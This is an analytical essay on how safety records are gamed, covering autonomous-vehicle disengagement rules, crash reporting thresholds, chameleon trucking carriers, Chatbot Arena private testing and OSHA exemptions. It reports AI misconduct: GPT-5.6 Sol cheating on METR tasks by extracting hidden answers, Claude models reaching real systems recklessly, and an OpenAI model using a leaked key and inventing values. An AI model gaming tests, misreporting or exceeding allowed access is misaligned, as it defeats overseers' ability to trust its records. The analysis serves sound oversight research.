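From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a car left autonomous mode, which the state called a *disengagement*. The Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) says a disengagement can occur when the technology fails or when the safety driver "needs to take immediate control". Someone therefore had to judge whether the driver had needed to take over. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the state's 2026 rules describes the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company could presumably have read the requirement narrowly or broadly too.

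In 2019 Waymo's cars drove an average of 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise's drove 12,221, according to Claims Journal. Zoox averaged about 1,700 miles and Apple 118, up from one the year before, though Apple had also cut its test mileage sharply. Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip without a disengagement. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a rate as high as one disengagement every four miles.

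The companies' explanations made the figures harder to compare. The law firm Fenwick (2020) found that many companies used the phrase "perception discrepancy", which could mean anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction. A "planned" disengagement could be a deliberate test or a failure the company expected because its software was so immature. Toyota Research Institute described nearly all of its disengagements as proactive decisions by the safety driver, which could describe any kind of disengagement. These explanations gave outsiders little information for counting the disengagements again under a common rule.

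The companies themselves criticized the measure. Waymo said that it gave no relevant insight into its technology, and Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called the idea that it showed commercial readiness a myth. Both companies had far better figures than Zoox or Apple, so they weren't just making excuses for poor results. Chris Urmson, the head of Aurora, worried that the pressure of the count would affect safety drivers' decisions. If so, the measure could make testing more dangerous as well as less informative. Fenwick adds that some companies accused competitors of moving to easier roads to improve their figures.

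Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous transport, found some of these objections disingenuous, because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement even though state rules already required them to. Pete Kelly, an automotive analyst, wanted policymakers to specify when a driver should take control.

The Department always said that people shouldn't use the reports to compare companies. As far as these accounts show, no permit depended on a particular disengagement rate, so the reward for a low count was mainly reputation. The accounts show that companies had some discretion over what to count, but not how many takeovers any company left out.

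### What California counts now

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. A takeover by a test driver now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies and other stakeholders had proposed this change, arguing that the old rule produced too many reports of harmless events. The Department agreed that disengagement reports had provided no meaningful insight into safety.

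This removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove some useful failures. Suppose a driver takes over because the car is about to turn into the wrong lane, although its equipment and software are working normally. It is unclear whether the car's bad decision counts as a "malfunction". This kind of takeover is also the closest parallel to a claims handler catching a wrong payment, and the company has the data needed to classify it.

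Other parts of the new rules leave companies less discretion. For example, companies must report hard braking. In February, when the rules were still a proposal, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) described this as braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour. Sensor data can show whether braking met that definition without anyone judging whether it was necessary. However, the definition covered only roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, so an emergency stop on a 25-mile-per-hour residential street would not have counted.

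Companies must also report miles travelled and driverless cars that become immobilised. The old duty to report disengagements didn't apply to cars with a deployment permit, so a company that earned more autonomy for its cars also had less to report. The February proposal extended the reporting of system failures and immobilised cars to those with deployment permits. As a further check, police officers have been able since July 1, 2026 to issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

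California made these changes after years of published results, and partly at the industry's urging. Nobody can directly compare the new count of system failures with the old count of disengagements. But the state also required companies to report events they previously didn't have to, which is hard to explain as an effort to make the record look cleaner.

The state also requires a light-duty vehicle to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before its manufacturer can apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If a manufacturer completed one of those phases without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate would still be about one every 17,000 miles. Assessing safety therefore depends heavily on the *safety case* that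 manufacturers must also submit, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operations are safe.

### Federal crash thresholds

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator in the Cruise case, has also narrowed what companies must report. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* took effect on June 16, 2025, and covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person stays responsible.

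| Event | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other crash with over $1,000 of property damage | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other crash with less damage, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
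| Other crash with less damage, if another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

The order makes some kinds of redefinition difficult. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't exclude it on the grounds that the software handed back control at the last moment. A car that touched nothing still counts as involved if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to another vehicle's crash. Companies must report crashes on the basis of allegations, before verifying the facts.

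NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, confirms that the agency is keeping the order in this form for now and plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA rejected calls to add near misses, because of the extra work for companies, and calls to require independent verification, which would also delay reports. It also refused to narrow its definition of a crash. Marsh's *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2026), submitted on behalf of the company Robo Shepherd, had objected that the definition includes many events manufacturers can't influence.

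The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. NHTSA justifies it by saying that, after thousands of reports, it has found minor collisions less useful for detecting defects. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the programme but criticised the exclusions and the lack of action on underreporting. The amendment also ended the monthly reports in which companies stated that they had no crashes to report. When a company submits nothing, readers can no longer tell whether it had no crashes that month or missed a report, although NHTSA does look for missing cases in police reports, news stories and complaints.

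The order's thresholds are sensible for alerting NHTSA to possible defects, which is its purpose, but they would be less suitable for deciding whether a car should drive with less supervision. NHTSA doesn't collect total mileage through the order, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. Anyone comparing crash counts from before and after June 2025 would also have to apply the new thresholds to the older crashes. One reason NHTSA gave for keeping the 30-second rule was that changing it could make trends harder to compare.

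### Three scores for the same model

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a counting rule can matter. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

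| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that the counting rule also changes the model's rank. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks either slightly below or far above it. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, which makes estimates in that range unstable.

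Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. In a simpler record, discarding them can lower the failure rate almost as much as counting them as successes. Suppose the claims agent settles 286 claims correctly, gets four wrong and cheats on ten. Its failure rate is 4.7% if the insurer counts the ten as failures, 1.3% if it counts them as successes and 1.4% if it discards them.

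These time horizons measure capability, so a longer one doesn't show whether a model is safe to leave alone with longer tasks. A high figure helps a developer to sell the model, while a low one helps it to show that the model is below a dangerous level of capability. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend instead of choosing one of the three figures.

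METR used a standard rule and published the alternatives, so readers can see how much the choice matters. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Which AI incidents the law counts

A developer could also claim a clean record by counting only the incidents that it must report by law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report *critical safety incidents*. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives a threshold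 of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The California Legislature gave developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Both periods start at discovery, so a developer that takes six weeks to notice a problem can still report it on time.

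Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination. The public may also learn little about the incidents that do count. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records laws and that the Office will publish only an anonymised summary each year. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents, so developers aren't the only possible source.

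With thresholds this high, a developer could truthfully say that it had no critical safety incidents in a year when its models often misbehaved. For example, the OpenAI model that used a leaked access key and invented nine values doesn't appear to have injured anyone. A case of deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer will usually be the first to judge whether it does.

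The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* more broadly, as any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights also counts. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit will be 10 days if someone dies, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

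Because the definition covers indirect harm, a provider can't exclude an incident just because a person made the final decision. Near misses still don't count, and many systems fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that only settles claims. The insurer would then need its own definition of a failure.

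### Blaming a partner or a user

An organisation can explain a failure truthfully and still be wrong to remove that failure from the record. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude models reached real systems during security exercises. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how the models were told they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic could truthfully blame the test environment, and at first it did so for three of the incidents. But a faulty environment doesn't explain everything a model does in it. Anthropic later used "biased reasoning" for interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing, and "recklessness" for persisting despite likely harm.

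Lemieux and Abouzeid separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. They also distinguish between responsibility for preventing an incident and blame for it. They point out that a developer who treats an incident as acceptable is giving only its own view. The people whose systems the agent entered may disagree.

For a gate, the insurer needs to know how often the agent will pay the wrong amount in the conditions where it will work. Suppose the claims team can prove that a quarter of the agent's errors come from dates that an outside company scanned incorrectly. Leaving those errors out raises the pass probability from 3.0% to 7%. But if the same company keeps scanning the documents, about 29 of the agent's 116 errors in the next 10,000 claims will come from bad scans, and those claimants will still receive the wrong amount. If the insurer has replaced the company,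 leaving out the old scanning errors may give a better forecast, provided that the new company's scans are more accurate.

Errors that start with a customer need similar care. Some forms are so incomplete that no one could settle the claim correctly. In other cases, an experienced handler would have noticed a mistake, such as an accident date later than the date of the claim, and called the customer. The customer made the first mistake in these cases, but the agent failed to catch it, and the agent will receive more forms like these after review falls to 5%.

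## Restarting the record or choosing the best of several

An insurer that controls which claims the agent receives and what counts as a failure can still misjudge what the record describes. The record may be for one version of a model, a configuration (the model with its instructions, tools and settings), or the company that sells it. Whoever chooses between these decides which past failures count against the system.

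Suppose the claims agent goes through three versions, and each handles 100 claims. The first version fails three times, the second once and the third never. The developer can truthfully report no failures in 100 claims for the third version, or four failures in 300 for all three. The clean record sounds much better, but both records support an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. Which record is the better guide depends on how much the developer changed between versions, which the counts don't show.

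### Leaving a bad record behind

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) keeps the safety history of each US trucking and bus company under a registration number. A company with a bad history can close, register again and start with an empty record. The industry calls these companies *chameleon carriers*. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. FMCSA had ordered the bus operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had continued under a new identity. At the time, a company could reapply online with the same name, address and phone number, and FMCSA had no process for detecting the match.

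GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) looked for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an older company that had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine or an order to stop operating. Of about 326,000 applicants from 2005 to 2010, 5,640 matched. By the end of 2010, 18% of them had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other applicants. The gap may partly reflect differences in how much the companies drove, because GAO calculated crash rates per company rather than per mile and included applicants that never began operating.

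A match doesn't prove evasion, because owners also re-register after a divorce, a death or a move, and unrelated companies sometimes choose the same name. GAO found that older companies with a motive to evade were about twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one. If innocent reasons for a match were equally common in both groups, about half of the matches among companies with a motive would be evasion.

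FMCSA responded to the Sherman crash by vetting new bus companies, and later household movers. Of 3,002 movers that applied, 527 switched to applying as freight carriers, which FMCSA didn't yet vet, and officials suspected that some had switched to avoid vetting. GAO reports that FMCSA extended vetting to freight carriers in February 2016. Even so, some carriers seem to have kept restarting under new numbers. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* describes 32 carriers that together declared 38 vehicles, while roadside inspectors recorded 6,082. Inspectors stopped one Ford pickup 15 times under seven carrier numbers.

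US rules already let FMCSA combine the safety records of related companies, but Mondaq's *Chameleon Carriers* describes enforcement of the ban on such evasion as "essentially nonexistent" so far. In May 2026 the Department of Transportation launched a registration system that checks applicants' government identification and scans their faces, according to Blaze Media's *Fraudulent trucking carriers just ran out of road with new registration system* (2026). FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would also let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately.

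Software is easier to rename than a trucking company, and inspectors can't identify it by a licence plate. A developer could sell the same claims agent under a new product name. Checking whether the files are identical would expose an exact copy but miss one with a trivial change. An insurer could still use GAO's method to look for new products that closely resemble an old one with a bad record.

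The value of a new name depends on how buyers treat an empty record. A new trucking company can start operating long before its first safety audit. By contrast, under the insurer's gate, an agent without a record goes back to full review, and at a failure rate of 1.16% it has only a 3.0% chance of passing. The gate therefore gives a developer little reason to abandon a bad record, unless the developer can keep trying.

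### When a good record is worth abandoning

A good record can also be worth giving up if its owner can first profit from the trust it has earned. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can easily replace its identity. The paper's main application is blockchain markets, where anyone can register an agent without revealing who controls it.

The agent's reputation has two parts. $F$ is its average score and $M$ is the depth of the record behind that score. Together they determine $v$, the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent. In each period, the agent can work honestly or take what it can and restart. Without the security deposits that the paper also studies, the value of its position is

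$$V(F,M) = \max\{\theta v - k + \beta V_0,\;\; f v - c + \beta V(F',M')\}.$$

The first option is to cheat, keep a share $\theta$ of the business in hand, pay $k$ to restart, and continue as a newcomer, a position worth $V_0$. The second is to work honestly, earn a fee $f$ on each dollar of business, spend $c$ on quality, and move to a new score $F'$ and depth $M'$. The agent chooses $c$ to maximize the value of honest work. The discount factor $\beta$ is the value today of a dollar in the next period.

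A better reputation makes both options more valuable, because the agent has more future fees to lose and more money within reach. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputation changes very slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee on the same dollar of business forever. In the paper's main numerical example, a cheating agent can take 70% of the business in hand and an honest one earns 6%. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the future fees are worth 60%, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, but if $\beta$ is 0.95, they are worth 120%, and a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. The condition shows only how temptation changes as reputation grows, so an agent may still prefer honesty at every level of reputation.

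Cheating is also generally less attractive when the agent must restart under a new identity than when it keeps its old one with a lower score, because keeping the old identity preserves the depth of its record. In trucking, however, offenders used new identities to escape bad records. The two findings are compatible because a restart erases any record, good or bad. Restarts become a problem when the owner can choose between restarting and keeping the old record based on which is more convenient.

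Gatta and colleagues derive their results theoretically and don't test them on real markets. Their model is also a better fit for an agent that handles customers' money than for one that settles claims. The closest equivalent for the claims developer might be to replace the agent with a cheaper, less accurate model once review has fallen to 5%, so that the new model benefits from the trust the better one had earned.

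### The best of several trials

A developer that can start again after each failure doesn't need a good agent to pass the gate. Let $q$ now be the chance that one trial passes, and suppose that the developer runs $N$ independent trials. Each fails with probability $1-q$, so all of them fail with probability $(1-q)^N$. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

For the claims agent, $q$ is 3.0%, so 20 trials give it a 46% chance of passing at least once. The trials could be 20 copies of the agent at different branches or 20 attempts in a row. Unlike a team that selects easy tasks, the developer can give every trial the full mix of claims and record every failure in it. The record still misleads because the insurer sees only the trial that passed.

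| Trials | Agent with a 1.16% failure rate passes at least once | Agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 74% |
| 5 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 46% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 78% | Almost 100% |

With one trial, the better agent is about 25 times as likely to pass as the worse one, but with 20 trials it is only about twice as likely, so the insurer can infer much less from a pass about which agent it has.

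An insurer that knows $N$ can correct for it. The chance that at least one of $N$ trials gets through $n$ tasks cleanly is at most $N(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the true failure rate. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about

$$p \approx \frac{3+\ln N}{n}.$$

For the best of 20 trials of 300 claims, the bound is 2% instead of 1%. The insurer could bring it back to 1% by requiring about 600 clean claims.

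The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that all the agents are equally good. If 20 copies handle the same 300 claims, they will tend to fail on the same ones, and the chance that at least one passes will be below 46%. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best has value. For example, if half of a developer's versions fail on 0.5% of claims and half on 2%, about 99% of those that pass a single trial will have the lower failure rate.

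### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these comparisons. They found that some companies could test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the best score. From January to March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

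To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high by luck alone. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

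Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report the result inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points from ten versions in the summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. The simulated versions differ in true quality, so part of either gain would be a real improvement. Users would benefit from that part if the company released the winning version, but Singh and colleagues point out that the model on the leaderboard may not match the one customers can use.

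Extra trials can also help a developer prepare for the next trial, because each private version collects more of the questions that users ask. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the training did little for other tasks. The claims developer could likewise study the 300 claims from each failed trial. That would be useful practice for a trial with new claims, but if the insurer reused the same ones, the result would mean little.

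Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. They also accept that private testing has good uses, such as testing unfinished models anonymously. They want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once. A high score on Chatbot Arena brings publicity rather than autonomy, so the study shows what companies did with repeated trials but not how they would behave if the results determined a system's autonomy.

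### Choosing when a trial ends

A team can get a similar advantage from a single long trial if it chooses where the counting starts and stops. Suppose the insurer grants autonomy after any 300 consecutive claims without a failure. The expected number of claims before the agent achieves this is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-300}-1}{p},$$

which is about 2,770 when $p$ is 1.16%. At 210,000 claims a year, that takes about five days. The agent will fail about 32 times on the way, and none of those failures will be in the run that earns its autonomy.

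A gate with a maximum failure rate has the same weakness. If the insurer requires a recorded rate of 1% or less after exactly 1,000 claims, the agent passes 39% of the time. If the team can check after every 100 claims and stop as soon as the rate is low enough, the agent passes 84% of the time, because it needs to meet the limit at only one of ten checks. Stopping a trial early because the agent is doing badly protects claimants, and it distorts the record only if the team then leaves that trial out of it.

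Developers also have good reasons to discard early trials. Testing a prototype is supposed to reveal faults, and a developer that fixes them shouldn't have the prototype's failures counted against it forever. Suppose a failed trial leads the developer to cut the failure rate on hard claims from 5% to 1%. The agent's true failure rate falls to 0.36%, and it passes its next trial 34% of the time, so the old trial is a poor guide to the new version. If the developer changes nothing that matters, the agent again has a 3.0% chance of passing.

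An outsider who sees only the final record can't tell these cases apart unless the developer registered each trial before it began or explains what it changed after each one. A second trial on new claims would also help, if the developer gets only one attempt at it. An unchanged agent that had 20 chances at the first trial would pass both only 1.4% of the time, while an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would pass both about 74% of the time.

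### A minor update after 300 clean claims

Suppose the claims agent has completed 300 claims without a failure, and only 5% of its claims are now reviewed. The developer then releases a new version of the underlying model and calls the update minor. The insurer has to decide whether the 300 claims still count toward the agent's record.

One argument for keeping the record after an update is that most of the system is the same, so the old claims are still evidence about it. Restarting after every update could also make the agent less safe, because a developer that knows about a fault might leave it unfixed to protect the agent's autonomy. How long a restart takes depends on how much work the agent does. For the insurer, 300 more claims under full review would take about half a day and cost $2,850 in extra checks. A system that handles ten tasks a week would need seven months to complete as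 many. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would have a 26% chance of failing the new trial.

The case for restarting is that "minor" is the developer's own description, and a small change can have a large effect. In the earlier example of an agent that escalated nine in ten hard claims, escalating only half of them raised its errors from 26 to 66 per 10,000 incoming claims. The developer could do this by changing one setting, without changing the model. Small changes also accumulate. Ten updates that each raise the failure rate by a tenth would multiply it by 2.6, and the insurer would probably not notice any one of them.

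A compromise is to discount the old record. If each old claim counts as half a claim, the 300 become 150 and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2%. Another 150 clean claims would bring it back to 1%. Choosing the discount is difficult. Chishti and colleagues propose giving more weight to recent results, and Gatta and colleagues measure the depth of a record in a similar way. But age is a poor measure of how much a system has changed, because a developer may leave a model unchanged for a year or replace it within a day.

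The insurer could learn more by running the old and new versions on the same stored claims and comparing their decisions. If the decisions match on all 3,000 claims, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of changed decisions. On similar claims, the update could therefore have raised the failure rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. If the decisions differ on 30 claims, staff need to examine only those 30 to see which version was right. The comparison is less useful if the developer trained the new version on the stored claims, or if the agent normally has to ask claimants for information that isn't in the files. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the insurer should run the old version twice to see how often its decisions change without an update.

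If few decisions change, the insurer could reasonably keep the record and fully review the next 60 claims. An updated version that failed on 5% of claims would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in those 60. The review could easily miss a smaller increase in the failure rate, so it can't replace the comparison. The insurer should restart the record if many decisions change for the worse, or if the update lets the agent settle claims that it used to escalate.

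The insurer should also apply the same rule to bad records. A developer that calls an update minor after 300 successes shouldn't be able to call a similar one a new product after three failures. The insurer could check for this much as GAO did with trucking companies, by comparing how often developers declare a new product after a bad run and after a good one.

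## What happened when good records earned exemption from inspection

The insurer's gate is a *performance-based exemption*, relief from inspection or another duty granted for good recorded results. Regulators have granted such exemptions to factories and other worksites for more than forty years, and some programmes lasted long enough for auditors to find out what happened afterwards.

The main argument for these exemptions is that inspectors are scarce. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated about 1.1 million facilities and inspected or evaluated 21,000, according to Stafford's *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (2008). At that rate, a facility could expect a visit about once every 52 years. Inspecting a careful plant takes up its working time and leaves inspectors less time for careless ones. The prospect of an exemption can also give firms a reason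 to behave better.

### Harrington's two groups

Winston Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, showed how such exemptions could work. He wanted to explain why firms obeyed environmental rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely punished violations. For example, *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that Connecticut officials found about 800 violations in an average year and imposed 21 penalties, which averaged $221.

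In Harrington's model, the regulator inspects firms in group 1 rarely and firms in group 2 often. A firm caught violating the rules in group 1 moves to group 2. If an inspector finds that a firm in group 2 is complying, the firm has a chance of returning to group 1. Firms in group 2 therefore comply both to avoid a fine and to escape the frequent inspections. A firm in group 2 will comply if

$$c \le p_2F_2 + \beta\, p_2\, u\,(V_2 - V_1).$$

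Here $c$ is the cost of complying for one period, $p_2$ is the chance of an inspection in group 2, $F_2$ is the fine, and $u$ is the chance that a firm found complying returns to group 1. $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the firm's expected total costs from now on in groups 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The first term on the right is the expected fine, and the second is the value of possibly returning to group 1.

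Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students. Firms in group 1 faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in group 2 faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The discount factor was 0.9. A firm in group 2 with no chance of returning to group 1 would pay at most 150 to comply, which is its expected fine. If a clean inspection gave it a 90% chance of returning, it would pay up to about 350.

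| Cost of complying | 90% chance of return after a clean inspection | 10% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Always complies | Always complies |
| 100 | Complies only in group 2 | Complies only in group 2 |
| 200 | Complies only in group 2 | Never complies |
| 375 | Never complies | Never complies |

With a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, a firm spends about 31% of its time in group 2 and complies whenever it is there. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly over time and always charged the higher fine, the expected fine would be about 88, and the firm would never comply.

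However, the same firm breaks the rules whenever it is in group 1. In the experiment, students in this situation complied 63% of the time in group 2 and 11% in group 1, where inspections were rare. The theory predicted 100% and 0%, so the students responded to the incentives, but less sharply than it assumes.

Some evidence from real firms fits the model. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, in which a mill caught violating the rules was inspected more often for the next three to six months. In a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections deterred later violations, though only slightly. But Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold when firms' costs differ and the regulator doesn't know them. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest another explanation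 for the same puzzle, that regulators tolerate some violations in return for compliance elsewhere.

### When firms report on themselves

Harrington assumed that inspections always show correctly whether a firm is complying. Cason and Gangadharan say that this assumption isn't critical when there are two groups. It matters more if the regulator adds a third group that firms can never leave. If inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm, however careful, eventually ends up in that group. An insurer that permanently barred agents after a few recorded failures would have the same problem with false alarms.

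Firms in Harrington's model don't write the record that decides their group, which is the bigger difference from the insurer's gate. A firm returns to group 1 only after an inspector has seen it comply. Suppose instead that the regulator uses the firms' own reports. Each period, 45% of the group 2 firms that report compliance return to group 1, the same rate as for complying firms before. A violating firm, which could not return before, now returns half as often as a complying one, because the regulator discovers a false report only if an inspector visits. The most that a firm will pay to comply falls from about 350 to about 210.

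Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that self-reporting also has advantages. A regulator doesn't have to spend money detecting violations that firms admit, and firms face less risk because they accept a guaranteed penalty instead of the chance of a larger one. This supports rewarding admissions of failure more than it supports rewarding reports of success, because a firm that reports success may have nothing to admit or may be hiding something.

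An exempt firm can also keep a good reputation because nobody checks. Heyes notes that regulators usually label a polluter "compliant" until they have shown that it isn't. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

### The Voluntary Protection Programs

In 1982 OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, created the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) for worksites with exemplary safety. According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a site could join only if it had run a safety management system for at least a year, had no enforcement action in progress, had no wilful violation in the previous three years, and had injury and illness rates below its industry's average. Three to five OSHA staff then spent about four days at the site, sometimes helped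 by volunteers from other member sites.

Members no longer received programmed inspections, the routine visits that OSHA schedules in advance. OSHA still inspected them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint, and it re-evaluated sites in Star, the top tier, every three to five years. Members needed more than a good injury record to get the exemption.

Like an insurer that wants to save on checking, OSHA had its own reasons to make admission easier. It gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members, and membership rose from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. According to GAO, OSHA relaxed the injury requirement in 2008. A site's three-year average injury rate had previously needed to be below its industry's latest annual rate, but could now be compared with the industry's rate from any one of the last three years. The Department of Labor's Inspector General dates a similar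 change to 2003.

GAO looked at what happened after 32 workers died at 30 member sites from January 2003 to August 2008. The programme's files contained no record of any action by its staff, so GAO interviewed the staff and read the separate inspection files. Five sites had left voluntarily, five were on one-year conditional status, and inspectors were still investigating three. The other 17 remained members until their next scheduled review, including one where workers had died in three separate incidents. Another site kept its Star status after inspectors cited it for ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious. One of the ten concerned discrepancies in its injury logs.

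The injury rates were also unreliable. GAO compared the rates sites reported with those OSHA found during its visits, and they differed at 35% of the sampled sites with data from both sources. One site had reported a rate of zero when the real figure was 1.7 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers. GAO doesn't say how many of the errors made sites look safer, so the 35% isn't a measure of underreporting. But some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries.

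OSHA could have checked the rates against workers' medical records, but its regional offices needed written permission to see them. In almost 80% of cases, they hadn't obtained it before visiting. OSHA agreed to improve its documentation and controls. It also said that injury and death rates had to remain a meaningful part of any evaluation, while it looked for other measures.

### Six years to remove a member

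Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 236 of 1,834 members, or 13%, either had injury rates above their industry's average or had received citations for breaking safety rules. Injury rates were above average at 157 of these sites. The other 79 had received citations for serious, wilful or repeat violations after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals, and 55 of them remained in the programme with no change in status.

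A site with high injury rates could stay in the program for up to six years. OSHA took no compulsory action until a site's three-year average was too high, and small sites could use the best three of their last four years. A site with too high an average then had two more years to reduce its rate before OSHA asked it to leave. Of 108 sites that had exceeded the average for three years, OSHA had either documented no action or not imposed a required improvement plan at 28. After corrections to the data, 127 sites were also at least six months overdue for re-evaluation.

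OSHA had told Congress that the average member's injury and illness rates were 52% below its industry's average. The Inspector General checked the data behind this claim for 63 sites and found that the rates for 38 differed by at least 50% from those in OSHA's own on-site reports. Auditors chose these sites by judgement rather than at random, so the result may not apply to all members. Officials said some of the differences were due to timing.

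OSHA's *Response to OIG's Draft Audit Report No. 02-13-203-10-105* (2013) acknowledged problems with data and late reviews but called the 13% figure misleading. OSHA argued that a site with an above-average injury rate isn't necessarily failing to protect its workers, because injury rates describe the past and fluctuate, especially at small sites. It added that only about 6% of members had exceeded the average over three years.

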